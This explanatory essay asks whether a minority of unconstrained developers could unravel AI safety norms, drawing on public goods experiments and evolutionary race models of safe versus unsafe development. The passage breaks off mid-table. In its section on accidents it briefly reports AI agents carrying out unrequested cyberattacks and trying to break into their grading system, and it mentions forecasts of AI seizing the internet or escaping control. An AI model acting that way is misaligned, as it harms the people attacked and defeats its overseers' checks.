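# Can a small group of unconstrained developers unravel safety norms across an AI industry?

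## What it would mean for safety norms to unravel

A restraint norm in AI development is a shared expectation that developers will move more slowly or spend more money for the sake of safety. Many such norms have little legal backing. For example, in September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and President Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A developer that ignores such a norm avoids the delay or expense and still benefits from everybody else's care. The worry is that a few such developers could cause the norm to unravel, meaning that developers who had followed it would drop it because others did not follow it.

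### Who restrains what, and who might refuse

Testing before release is probably the least controversial form of restraint. The developer checks, for instance, whether a new model would help someone carry out a cyberattack, and holds the launch until the safeguards work. Outside evaluators do this checking independently of the developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants them to have ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. He points to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. Withholding a model costs more, since the developer has already paid to train it and earns nothing from it.

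Slowing development, or pacing, goes further by limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. It need not mean halting training, and the delays can be short. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to wait only 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on its successors. Lotz adds that both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI acknowledge the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

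A developer can follow some of these norms and refuse others, so "unconstrained developer" describes a company's conduct under a particular norm rather than the company as a whole. Developers can also change their position on a norm. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk, whose company competes at the frontier (the small group building the most capable models), had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. In September 2026, he endorsed Amodei's essay within about an hour.

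A company that trails the frontier might refuse differently, by publishing its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can then run the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. A developer in another country may answer to a government that never agreed to the norm, and may doubt the motives of those who did. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributes the American appeal to a wish to keep market dominance. The article is evidence of the newspaper's stance, not of the Americans' motives, but a developer who believes it will feel little obligation to follow the norm.

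A developer can also refuse to follow safety norms while believing the danger is real. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this problem among states, where each country benefits when others restrict dangerous capabilities but would rather keep its own advantages.

### A game with twenty tokens

Economists study this temptation with the public goods game. Four players get 20 tokens each and decide, at the same time, how many to put into a common pot. Each player earns the tokens they kept plus 0.4 tokens for every token in the pot, whether or not they contributed. Fischbacher and Gächter ran the game with these numbers, for real money, among 140 students in Zurich (*Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, 2009). Fehr and Gächter had used the same numbers in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999).

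If each player pays in either everything or nothing, there are five possible outcomes:

| Players who pay in | Each payer earns | Each free rider earns | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

A token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it and 0.4 to a player who pays it in. Paying in all 20 therefore costs a player 12, whatever the other three do. If all players care only about their own money, nobody pays in anything and each ends with 20, instead of the 32 each would have if everyone paid in all 20.

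The middle rows are more relevant to a minority of refusers. With one free rider among four, the free rider earns 44 and the three payers earn 24 each, which is still more than the 20 they would each get if everyone stopped paying. With two free riders, the remaining payers earn only 16 each, so they would be better off if everyone stopped. The norm therefore still benefits the payers as a group when one member refuses, but not when two do. Different numbers would change that threshold.

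The game fits AI only loosely. Tokens stand for the time and money that developers spend on safety, and the pot stands for fewer accidents and more public trust. But a careful developer also gets a private benefit. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this benefit is considerable. He says that recruits choose Anthropic for some safety practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, each token would return more than 0.4 to the developer that contributed it. If it returned more than 1, there would be no dilemma. Amodei has an obvious interest in this being true, and he grants in the same essay that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

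### Unravelling, displacement and accidents

The game leaves out disasters and any prize for finishing first, though both affect what a minority of developers can do. Such a minority can do damage in three ways, which are easy to confuse.

A safety norm unravels when developers who follow it see others refuse and then stop following it themselves. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others contribute more and less when others contribute less. Fischbacher and Gächter point out that such people cut their contributions when they observe, or merely believe, that others are free riding. Money alone does not explain this reaction, because free riding saves a player 12 tokens whether or not anyone else refuses. A player who cared only about money would have kept the tokens from the start.

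In a race, safety norms can unravel through strategic calculation alone, even if no competitor feels cheated. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which each competitor picks a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety means slower development. A competitor that cuts safety improves its chance of winning, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same.

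In displacement, developers who follow the norm keep following it but lose customers, investors and staff to faster developers, until the most capable models come from companies that never accepted the restraint. Amodei's worry about China is of this kind. In the passage that Berkowitz quotes, he argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because beyond that point the projects that did not slow down would pull ahead. How much room that leaves is disputed. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

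An accident can cause harm even while the safety norm holds and no developer that follows it falls behind. In 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the system that graded their work. The economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group that behaved no better could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, though this is one executive's forecast in an essay arguing for a slowdown. Similar but milder incidents elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic, show that accidents can happen even when no developer has rejected the norm, but a developer that skips precautions makes them more likely.

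These problems need different remedies. A company that is about to abandon the norms out of resentment may keep following them if it sees the refuser fined. A company that is losing customers needs the fine to be large enough to cancel the refuser's advantage. Accidents at a company that doesn't follow the norms can't be prevented by keeping the other companies compliant.

### Whether safety adds up

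In that last case, how much the others' care helps depends on how separate efforts combine. Economists had traditionally assumed that they add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two alternatives. The level everyone gets is set by the smallest contribution under a weakest-link rule and by the largest under a best-shot rule. A sea wall that several landowners build in stretches is a weakest-link good, because the water comes in at the lowest stretch.

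AI safety seems to include all of these. Many small pieces of safety research add up. One very good technique can serve the whole industry once its inventors publish it, which is close to best-shot. Keeping models from helping with a biological weapon is closer to weakest-link, because someone who wants the help will look for whichever capable model gives it.

Suppose the token game used a weakest-link rule, giving each player 1.6 times the lowest contribution instead of 0.4 times the sum. Four full contributors would still end with 32 tokens each, but a lone refuser would end with 20 rather than 44, and the other three would end with nothing. Refusing alone is therefore unprofitable, and Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found free riding to be lowest under this rule. But some developers may refuse for other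 reasons, for instance because they think the danger is imaginary. Such a developer does far more harm under the weakest-link rule than under the additive one. The refusal also removes the others' reason to keep contributing, since each contribution of 20 tokens, which would have been worth 32 to the group under the additive rule, now returns nothing. An accident-prone refuser can therefore also set off unravelling among followers who are acting sensibly.

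Most hazards probably lie between the extremes. In a later note, Hirshleifer covered such cases by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving the smaller ones more weight. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, if three developers contribute 20 each and a fourth contributes nothing, the safety level is 12 out of a possible 20. Equal weights would give 15, and the weakest-link rule would give zero. One reason to expect something in between is that careful developers can defend against careless ones. Amodei counts well-built AI among the best tools for doing so. If this is right, restraint keeps some of its value even when a competitor is reckless.

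### How a rare strategy spreads

Much of the evidence on races comes from evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price founded in 1973 with a mathematical account of contests between animals. Each player in these models follows a strategy rather than working out its best move. Players receive payoffs from their encounters with others, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common. *Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023) explains that the payoff represents biological fitness and depends on both the player's strategy and what the rest of the population is doing. For example, skipping safety tests might earn a developer a high payoff if its rivals are careful but a low one if they are reckless.

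Companies don't reproduce, so modellers usually treat the spread of strategies as imitation. Occasionally a developer compares its earnings with another's and may copy the other's strategy. The wider the gap in earnings, the more likely it is to copy.

A strategy invades when it starts out rare and spreads because it earns more than the common one. In a large population of payers who play the token game in random groups of four, a single free rider earns 44 while nearly everyone else earns 32, so others begin to copy. Each copier gains at first, but as free riders multiply, there are fewer payers to contribute and the free riders' earnings fall towards 20. The population ends up poorer even though each player switched to a strategy that earned more.

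Han's own models use a population of 100 development teams. Each team's strategy is to be safe, to be unsafe, or to be safe only as long as its competitors have been. Han calculates the chance that each strategy invades a population playing another one, then uses these chances to calculate how common each strategy will be in the long run. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reports that, for some combinations of speed and risk, unsafe conduct spreads even though the teams would be better off if all were safe.

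Whenever the unsafe strategy takes over a simulated industry, the change may represent companies copying their rivals (unravelling) or companies failing and being replaced by new ones (displacement). The same mathematics can describe both, so the outcome alone does not distinguish between them.

### Punishment, observability and group size

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of work on AI safety and AI ethics, found that researchers who study racing largely agree that competition erodes safety and disagree mainly over whether developers and states can make cooperation credible and enforceable. Three conditions are relevant to that disagreement, and researchers can vary each of them in experiments and models.

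Punishment capacity is the ability to penalize refusal by more than the refuser gains from it. In the token game, a fine of more than 12 tokens would be enough if it were certain to be imposed, but someone has to impose it and bear the expense. Fehr and Gächter found that students who could pay to punish one another kept contributions far higher than students who could not. It is much less clear what an AI company could do to punish a rival, especially one abroad.

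Observability is how reliably others can tell whether a developer follows the norm. In the basic public goods game, players learn only the total in the pot. A contributor who finds 60 tokens instead of 80 knows that 20 are missing, but not who kept them. The contributor can respond only by contributing less next time, which hurts honest players as much as the free rider. Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

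Group size covers both the number of developers and the number who refuse. Where safety depends on the weakest link, having more developers is itself a danger. If each developer independently had a one-in-ten chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refuser would be 34 percent among four developers and 88 percent among twenty. Where safety is the sum of everyone's contributions, a larger group can better withstand one refuser. With ten players and the same return of 0.4 per token, a lone free rider lowers each contributor's earnings from 80 to 72, a loss of a tenth, compared with a quarter in the group of four.

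## How people who cooperate react to one who does not

A safety norm can unravel only if developers' willingness to follow it depends on what others do. A developer that would test its models whatever its rivals did has no reason to stop when one of them refuses. Whether a norm unravels therefore depends heavily on how common conditional cooperators are and how closely they match what others do. Economists have measured both in people, but not in companies.

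### Asking players for a complete plan

Ordinary play of the token game reveals little about motives, because someone who contributes nothing may be selfish or may have given up on the others. To address this, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked 44 Zurich students for a complete plan. Each student first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a 21-row table showing how much they would contribute for each average contribution, from 0 to 20 tokens, by the other three members of the group.

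The entries could cost players real money. In each group, a die roll selected one player whose table would count, while the other three paid their ordinary contributions. If those three paid 4, 6 and 8 tokens, the average was 6, and a selected player who had entered 5 in the row for 6 paid 5. The students knew they would play only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. A player who cared only about money should have entered zero in all 21 rows.

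Thirteen students (30 percent) did exactly that. Half of the 44 were conditional cooperators. Only four of these 22 matched the others exactly, and most of the rest tended to pay less than the others did. Just 12 percent of the conditional cooperators' entries were higher than the average they were responding to. Another six students roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then paid less as the others paid more.

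Later experiments mostly found similar results. *Conditional Cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but very few people always paid in more than a minimal amount, whatever others did. FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a Russian replication as mixed. The share of conditional cooperators in the Russian sample was close to the Swiss share, but the other types appeared in different proportions.

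Some players might match others only because they don't realise that keeping tokens always pays more. The Zurich students had to answer ten questions about the payoffs correctly before they played, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Why contributions fall

Fischbacher and Gächter used the same table to find out why contributions decline when people play repeatedly. Their students filled it in and also played ten rounds, in groups that the computer reshuffled each time. Each round, they also guessed what the others would contribute and earned a little extra for accurate guesses. Based on their tables, 55 percent were conditional cooperators and 23 percent were free riders. Contributions began at about 8 tokens and fell by roughly 0.6 a round, and by the end all types were behaving much like free riders.

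Fischbacher and Gächter tested whether free riders caused the decline by running simulations that changed one assumption at a time. When every simulated player contributed exactly what they expected from the others, contributions stayed at 8 tokens. When the players followed the students' real tables, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory. Most people wanted to contribute somewhat less than the others, and each small shortfall lowered what everyone expected in the next round.

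In another simulation, Fischbacher and Gächter gave all players the same average table, so nobody was a pure free rider. Contributions still fell at nearly the same pace, although they levelled off towards the end. Fischbacher and Gächter concluded that free riders only speed up a decline that would happen anyway.

In the average table, each player contributes 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 tokens for every token the others contribute on average. If everyone contributed 8 tokens last round and expects the same again, each contributes 4.4 this round and 2.8 in the next, and contributions settle at about 1.7. But this average includes the free riders' zeros, so the simulation lowers everyone's contributions instead of removing the free riders. Without the zeros, each player contributes about 1.24 tokens plus 0.55 for every token the others contribute on average, and contributions that start at 8 settle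 at about 2.8. About five-sixths of the fall therefore remains without the free riders, so the conclusion still holds.

The same could happen with safety testing. If every developer tested for slightly less time than it believed its rivals did, testing periods would shrink year after year without anyone rejecting the norm. If one developer did openly reject it, observers would probably blame that developer too much for the decline.

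### One refuser among people who match exactly

A player who refuses to contribute does the most damage, relative to what would have happened otherwise, when everyone else exactly matches the average contribution of the other players. Suppose a group of four has one refuser, who always contributes nothing, and three matchers, who each contribute what the other members averaged in the last round. If the matchers start at 20 tokens, each contributes 13.3 in the next round, the average of 20, 20 and 0, and 8.9 in the round after that. Their contributions shrink by a third each round, and after ten rounds they are below 2 percent of where they started.

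In a group of ten, each matcher sees eight other matchers and one refuser. The matchers' contributions shrink by a ninth each round, falling to about 31 percent of their starting level after ten rounds. With *n* players, each round multiplies contributions by (*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1). The refuser causes the entire decline, because without one the matchers would keep contributing 20 tokens forever.

The table below combines this case with the self-serving matching seen in the Zurich experiments. "Shading" means paying 10 percent less than the others' average in the previous round.

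| Who is in the group | Matcher's contribution after ten rounds, group of four | Group of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matchers only | 100% | 100% |
| Matchers who shade | 35% | 35% |
| One refuser, the rest match exactly | 2% | 31% |
| One refuser, the rest shade | 0.6% | 11% |
| One refuser, one player who always pays 20, the rest match exactly | 50% | 54% |

When everyone cooperates slightly less than the others do, the damage is almost as great as that from one outright refuser in a group of ten, but far smaller in a group of four. How much blame a minority deserves therefore depends on the size of the group and on how closely the others match each other's cooperation. Frontier AI has few developers, so the smaller group is probably the better guide.

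Real people would react more slowly than these matchers. Fischbacher and Gächter found that when players guessed what the others would contribute, they gave a little over 40 percent of the weight to what the others had just contributed and nearly 60 percent to their own previous guess. If exact matchers formed their guesses this way, contributions after ten rounds would be about 22 percent in the group of four and 62 percent in the group of ten. In AI, ten rounds might take only a few years if developers reconsider their safety practices with every major model, but could take much longer if they do so only when they rewrite their policies.

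Having one member who always contributes changes the outcome more than having a larger group. In a group of four with one refuser, one player who always contributes 20 tokens, and two matchers, the matchers settle at 10, because each then sees contributions of 20, 10 and 0, which average 10. If *c* players always contribute 20 and *r* players always contribute nothing, the matchers settle at 20 × *c*/(*c* + *r*). The number of matchers affects only how quickly they get there. Two committed contributors and one refuser would hold the matchers at 13.3 tokens in a group of any size.

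Thöni and Volk found that such people are very rare, which makes this less comforting. Committed contributors also prevent a collapse only if matchers respond to the average contribution. If matchers copied the lowest contribution instead, as they might where safety depends on the weakest link, a single refuser would bring them all to zero in the next round, regardless of what the committed contributors gave.

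### Groups with a selfish member

de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2014), in *One bad apple?*, tested the effect of selfish members by deciding who played with whom. They identified each participant's type beforehand, then formed groups of selfish players, of conditional cooperators, or of both. Groups with more selfish members did worse, partly because those members paid in less. The conditional cooperators also paid less when they had selfish members in their group, and the effect grew with the number of selfish members.

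An early draft, *One Bad Apple* (de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel, 2009), gives the details. The 102 participants filled in a contribution table online and came to the laboratory on another day, where they played 15 rounds in fixed groups of three. Every token in the pot returned 0.5 to each member, rather than 0.4. About half of the participants learned how many members of each type their group contained.

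In the draft, players seemed to contribute more when they knew their group's make-up. In groups made up entirely of conditional cooperators, players who knew this contributed an average of 16.0 tokens in the first round, and players who didn't know contributed 9.5. But in a single round beforehand, the players who were about to be told had contributed 13.8, and the others had contributed 9.5. About two-thirds of the gap therefore existed before anyone was told the make-up, and the comparison involved only eight groups. In the published paper, de Oliveira and colleagues report that the results are not sensitive to this information. This finding is safer, and it suggests that people respond more to what others contribute than to a description of who they are.

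Selfish members may not be responsible for all of the decline. In the draft, contributions also fell in groups made up entirely of conditional cooperators. de Oliveira and colleagues attributed this to players reacting more strongly to disappointment than to pleasant surprises. Their estimates hardly support that explanation, since players cut their contribution by 0.067 tokens for each token by which the others fell short of expectations and raised it by 0.054 for each token above them. Self-serving matching explains the decline at least as well.

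These selfish players were also less extreme than the refuser in the worked example. In groups made up only of people whose tables marked them as selfish, members still contributed about 6 tokens each in the single round before the main game. Cooperation in a real group with one "bad apple" should therefore decline more slowly than the example's arithmetic implies. If a developer rejects a norm on principle, the decline may be closer to the calculated rate.

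### Seeing others break a norm

In the token game a free rider also costs the other players money, so it is hard to tell whether they are reacting to the bad example or to the loss. *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance* (Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment without that loss, in which no student's choice affected another student's money. Each of 842 students at the University of Pennsylvania chose a charity, and both the student and the charity started with $10. The student could give the charity any part of their own money, take any part of the charity's, or leave both amounts unchanged. In separate surveys, people judged taking to be the least appropriate choice.

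Students made 20 such decisions, the first alone and the rest in groups of two or four. Some never learned what the others in their group did, and their decisions hardly changed on average. Among those who saw every decision, the average outcome for the charity was $2.19 worse than in the first decision. For each dollar that the others in the group took on average, a student gave about 24 cents less in the next round. Seeing others give had no detectable effect, so bad examples accumulated without good ones offsetting them.

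More than 40 percent of the students took money in their first decision, so the takers were not a small minority. However, Bicchieri and colleagues found the same pattern in groups where takers were initially outnumbered. They found no difference between groups of two and four, but that range is too narrow to infer much about an industry.

The students who had given money in the first decision changed the most. They gave on average $5.12 less once they could see what others did, compared with a drop of $1.31 among givers who could not. Initial takers barely changed. A working-paper version, *Observability, Social Proximity, and the Erosion of Norm Compliance* (Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues, 2020), attributes the erosion to changed beliefs about the norm itself. The published version claims more cautiously that these beliefs explain part of the erosion. If people come to think that taking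 is acceptable, removing the original taker may not restore the norm.

In a third version, Bicchieri and colleagues showed students the others' decisions and also whether each of them had correctly answered a question about Philadelphia's baseball team. With this slight hint of having something in common, the average fall was 75 cents instead of $2.19. Students still followed bad examples, though only about half as strongly, and they now followed good ones too, giving 20 cents more for every dollar that others gave. Bicchieri and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a further test, with randomly assigned answers, to show that similarity was responsible and not just the extra information on the screen.

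A violation might also weaken other norms. *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* uses the term "norm spillover" for when people see someone break one norm and then comply less with a different one. In AI, open contempt for pacing might make developers less careful about testing. The experiments with charities can't show whether this happens, since they concern a single norm.

### What would make a company react like this

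Companies make decisions in groups, and groups may behave differently from individuals. *Teams Punish Less* (2013) compares the two in a public goods game in which players could pay to punish one another. Teams contributed more than individuals and punished less, whether they decided by majority or unanimously. This doesn't show that companies would be more forgiving, because other experiments have found groups to be more competitive and more selfish than individuals, and these teams had no shareholders.

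A company can also decide by calculation to hold back only if its rivals do. An extra month of testing puts it at little disadvantage if every rival also takes a month, but at a much greater one if a rival launches in the meantime. The limit Amodei sets on an American slowdown is a condition of this kind.

Other companies' motives affect which refusers are dangerous. A company weighing its commercial interests will ignore a reckless laboratory that is too far behind to take its customers, but a company whose staff resent being the only careful ones might react even to that laboratory. The experiments with students are mainly evidence about resentment and the tendency to follow others' example, so they support the claim that a weak refuser can unravel a norm only to the extent that companies share those reactions.

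A company could also put this condition in writing by promising to keep a safeguard only while its competitors keep a comparable one. If such clauses let companies match their least careful competitor, one refusal would spread through the industry at once. Clauses that also set a minimum each company must keep, regardless of its competitors, would limit the damage. If the matchers in the token game never went below 5 tokens, for example, the decline would stop there whatever the refuser did.

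Companies can only match the behavior they notice in their rivals. The news covers incidents but usually not months of uneventful testing, so a developer may come to believe that its rivals are less careful than they are. Evaluators would correct that impression if they reported compliance as well as failures. The charity experiment suggests that this would work best among developers that see themselves as alike. Laboratories that compete for the same recruits might see themselves that way, which would fit Amodei's claim that rivals adopt practices that attract staff. An American company and a Chinese one probably see themselves as less alike.

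Other companies may not react at all. A legal duty to test doesn't lapse when a competitor breaks the law, and a company that believes testing prevents expensive failures of its own has reason to keep testing alone. Such companies would resemble the committed contributors who are rare among students. For norms with no law behind them, Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that cooperation needs other support, such as punishment, communication or well-designed institutions.

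## When unsafe developers win the race

If unsafe companies reach valuable breakthroughs first, rivals have a commercial reason to copy them, even if they don't resent the free riding. How often that happens depends on how much the shortcuts speed up development and how often they end in disaster. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a race model in which both can vary.

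### A race in rounds

Two developers compete for a breakthrough that takes *W* rounds of safe work. In each round, a developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs *c* and moves the developer one step forward. Unsafe work avoids that cost and moves the developer *s* steps forward, where *s* is greater than 1. If *W* is 100 and *s* is 1.5, a developer that always works unsafely reaches the breakthrough after about 67 rounds.

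The two developers also sell products along the way. Each round brings in *b*, which they split in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first wins a much larger prize, *B*, and developers that tie share it. Han and colleagues mostly set *c* = 1, *b* = 4, *s* = 1.5 and *B* = 10,000. Leaving the prize aside, one round then pays:

| Own work | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
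| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

If two developers are both safe, each takes 2 from the market and spends 1 on safety. If only one is unsafe, it works faster and takes 2.4 of the 4 available, leaving the safe developer with 0.6 after paying for safety. A developer therefore earns more in every round by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses the same four payoffs in a game for people and language models.

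A developer that is always unsafe has probability *p* of causing a disaster and losing everything it earned in the race. One that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk. In the basic version, the disaster does not affect the rival. The model also includes a chance that others detect unsafe work, in which case the developer loses that round's income. Unless noted, the figures below leave out detection, so the risk of disaster is the only penalty for unsafe work.

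Averaged over all the rounds of a race, the payoffs are:

| Own strategy | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | *B*/2*W* + 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Always unsafe | (1 − *p*)(*sB*/*W* + 2.4) | (1 − *p*)(*sB*/2*W* + 2.0) |

The unsafe developer's prize appears as *sB*/*W* because the same prize, collected after fewer rounds, is worth more per round.

As in Han's other models, 100 developers race and sometimes imitate one another. One developer copies another's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β × gap)), where the gap is how much more the other earns on average and β sets how much earnings matter. With β at 0.1, a developer copies one that earns the same half the time and one that earns 10 more 73 percent of the time. It occasionally copies one that earns less, so a strategy can also spread by luck. New strategies appear so rarely that each one either dies out or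 spreads to every developer before the next appears.

### Near and distant prizes

A prize of 10,000 is worth 100 per round if the race takes 100 rounds, but only 0.01 per round if it takes a million. Han and colleagues call the short race the early regime, where the prize is worth far more than ordinary sales, and the long race the late regime, where the outcome depends almost entirely on sales. When they set the probability of disaster at 60 percent, unsafe developers took over in the early regime and safe ones in the late regime.

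Part of this difference comes from a third strategy, which resembles that of the conditional cooperators in the token game. A conditionally safe developer works safely in the first round, then copies its rival's previous move. This works well when the prize is distant. An unsafe rival earns 2.4 in the first round, and then both developers earn 2.0 per round. Two conditionally safe developers each earn 1.0 per round with no risk of disaster.

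In the late regime, always-safe developers are more likely to take over a population of unsafe developers than unsafe developers are to take over a population of always-safe ones when the probability of disaster exceeds 64 percent. For conditionally safe developers, the threshold is 25 percent.

If the prize is near, retaliation comes too late. After one round the unsafe developer is half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize because a rival that matches its speed from then on never catches up. Both safe strategies then need a disaster probability above 78 percent to succeed.

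However, the 25 percent figure is too favorable to conditionally safe developers. In the payoffs that Han and colleagues use, these developers never suffer a disaster, even when they face an unsafe rival and so work unsafely in every round after the first. If they ran the same risk as other unsafe developers, they would need a disaster probability above 50 percent. Retaliation would still help when the prize is distant, but much less.

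Detection also helps mainly when the prize is distant, because a developer caught being unsafe loses a round's sales but keeps its chance of the prize. If others detected half of all unsafe rounds, always-safe developers would have the advantage in the late regime at any disaster probability. In the early regime, such detection would hardly matter.

### Three thresholds

When the prize is near, the sales in each round are small enough to ignore. With a prize worth 100 per round, two safe developers earn 50 each. If one of them turns unsafe, it earns 150 × (1 − *p*) on average and the safe one earns nothing. Two unsafe developers earn an average of 75 × (1 − *p*) each. These payoffs give three thresholds for *p*.

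Developers as a group earn more from everyone being safe when 50 is greater than 75 × (1 − *p*), which means the probability of disaster, *p*, is above 33 percent. For any speed advantage *s*, the threshold is 1 − 1/*s*. Han and colleagues call the range below it an "innovation zone", where unsafe work is the better collective outcome, although up to a third of unsafe developers would meet with disaster there. The threshold counts only the developers' own earnings, and anyone who also counts harm to the public would put it much lower.

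A lone unsafe developer in a safe industry earns 150 × (1 − *p*), while nearly everyone else earns 50. Unsafe development therefore fails to spread only if *p*, the probability of disaster, exceeds 67 percent. The general threshold is 1 − 1/(2*s*). Han and colleagues do not give this threshold, but it follows from their payoffs.

Safety has the advantage in the long run only when *p* is above 78 percent, or 1 − 1/(3*s*), where safe and unsafe developers earn the same in an evenly divided industry. In such an industry, safe developers meet a safe rival half the time and average 25, while unsafe ones average 112.5 × (1 − *p*). Between 67 and 78 percent, a lone unsafe developer usually fails, but enough others will eventually copy it by chance for unsafe work to become more profitable. A return to safety is much harder, because a lone safe developer in an unsafe industry earns nothing, so nobody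 has a reason to copy it.

| Speed advantage *s* | All-safe industry earns more above | Lone unsafe developer fails above | Safety wins in the long run above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 55% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| 3 | 67% | 83% | 89% |

Han and colleagues call the range between the first and last thresholds the dilemma zone. In this range, developers would earn more if all were safe, but imitation leads them to unsafe work. The zone is wider when the speed advantage is small, because even a slight lead wins everything. With *s* at 1.1, shortcuts hardly speed up the industry, yet they can still spread from a single developer unless that developer's probability of disaster is above 55 percent.

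These are very high probabilities. It is hard to think of a shortcut in AI development that has had close to a two-in-three chance of ruining the company that took it. Taken at face value, the model implies that a single unsafe developer can unravel a safety norm whenever the prize is near, unless something other than fear of its own disaster restrains it.

### How large the minority must be

The same payoffs give a critical mass, the share of unsafe developers above which unsafe work spreads. Han and colleagues do not report one, but the calculation is short. If a share *x* of a large industry is unsafe, a safe developer earns 50 × (1 − *x*) on average, because it gets half the prize against safe rivals and nothing against unsafe ones. An unsafe developer earns 150 × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*/2). The two are equal when

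*x* = (1 − 2*k*)/(1 − *k*), where *k* = *s*(1 − *p*).

If the formula gives a negative number, any unsafe minority spreads. For a speed advantage of 1.5:

| Disaster probability | Share of unsafe developers needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | Any |
| 70% | 18% |
| 75% | 40% |
| 80% | 57% |
| 90% | 82% |

For example, when the probability of disaster is 70 percent and 10 percent of developers are unsafe, each unsafe developer earns about 43 and each safe one earns 45, so the unsafe share shrinks. If 30 percent are unsafe, they earn 38 each and safe developers earn 35, so safe developers begin to copy them.

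The size of the minority therefore matters only between 67 and 78 percent. Below that range, one refuser is enough to bring the others down, and above it, the refusers must already be a majority.

These shares depend on averaging payoffs per round, which makes a prize that arrives after 67 rounds count for one and a half times as much as the same prize after 100. This averaging suits a company that can start on the next breakthrough immediately. If developers cared only about whether they won, not how soon, unsafe developers would need to make up 33 percent of the industry at a disaster probability of 60 percent, and 57 percent at a disaster probability of 70 percent.

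They also depend on developers racing in separate pairs, so that most safe developers never meet an unsafe one. Frontier AI looks more like a single race that includes everyone. There, one unsafe developer would beat all the others to the prize, and on average it would earn more than they did at any disaster probability below 100 percent. Han and colleagues found that larger races widen the dilemma zone. With five developers in each race, safe behavior prevails in the long run only if the disaster probability exceeds 94 percent.

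### If a careful rival can inherit the prize

In the model, a safe developer that loses the race gets no prize even if disaster then ruins the winner, because the prize disappears. This assumption makes sense if the first breakthrough settles the contest for good, but not if the disaster is a lawsuit or a security breach that drives customers to a more careful competitor.

If the surviving developer instead collects the prize, a safe developer facing an unsafe one earns 60 on average, rather than nothing, when the probability of disaster is 60 percent. Two unsafe developers earn 48 each, since either may collect the prize if the other has a disaster. An unsafe minority still grows at first, but it stops at about 45 percent of the industry. When the probability of disaster is 70 percent, unsafe developers die out whatever their initial share, and even a single safe developer could make an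 entirely unsafe industry safe again.

This suggests that restraint can survive only if careful companies are still in business, and close enough to the frontier, when a reckless one fails. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of such models, describes AI development as winner-takes-most, which is milder than the winner-takes-all race above and leaves some room for a second chance.

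### If everyone suffers the disaster

The same review defends the assumption that disasters are private by arguing that many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first on developers and their immediate users. That is plausible for a botched product launch. It is less plausible for an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control, because the harm would not fall specifically on the company responsible.

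Han and colleagues tested a version in which the unsafe developer's disaster also destroys its rival's earnings. In the early regime the thresholds stayed the same, because a safe developer that lost the race had almost no earnings to destroy. In the late regime safety became harder to sustain, because staying safe no longer protected a developer from its rival's accident. With no detection, the disaster probability needed to sustain safety rose from 64 to 74 percent for always-safe developers and from 25 to 50 percent for conditionally safe ones.

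But a real disaster could cost a company far more than its earnings from one race. Suppose that it wipes out those earnings and also does damage as large as the entire prize, and that its probability is 60 percent whether one developer or both are unsafe. With a near prize and *s* at 1.5, the average payoffs are:

| Situation | No further damage | Further damage to the unsafe only | Further damage to both |
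|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, against a safe rival | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Unsafe, against a safe rival | 60 | −30 | −30 |
| Safe, against an unsafe rival | 0 | 0 | −90 |
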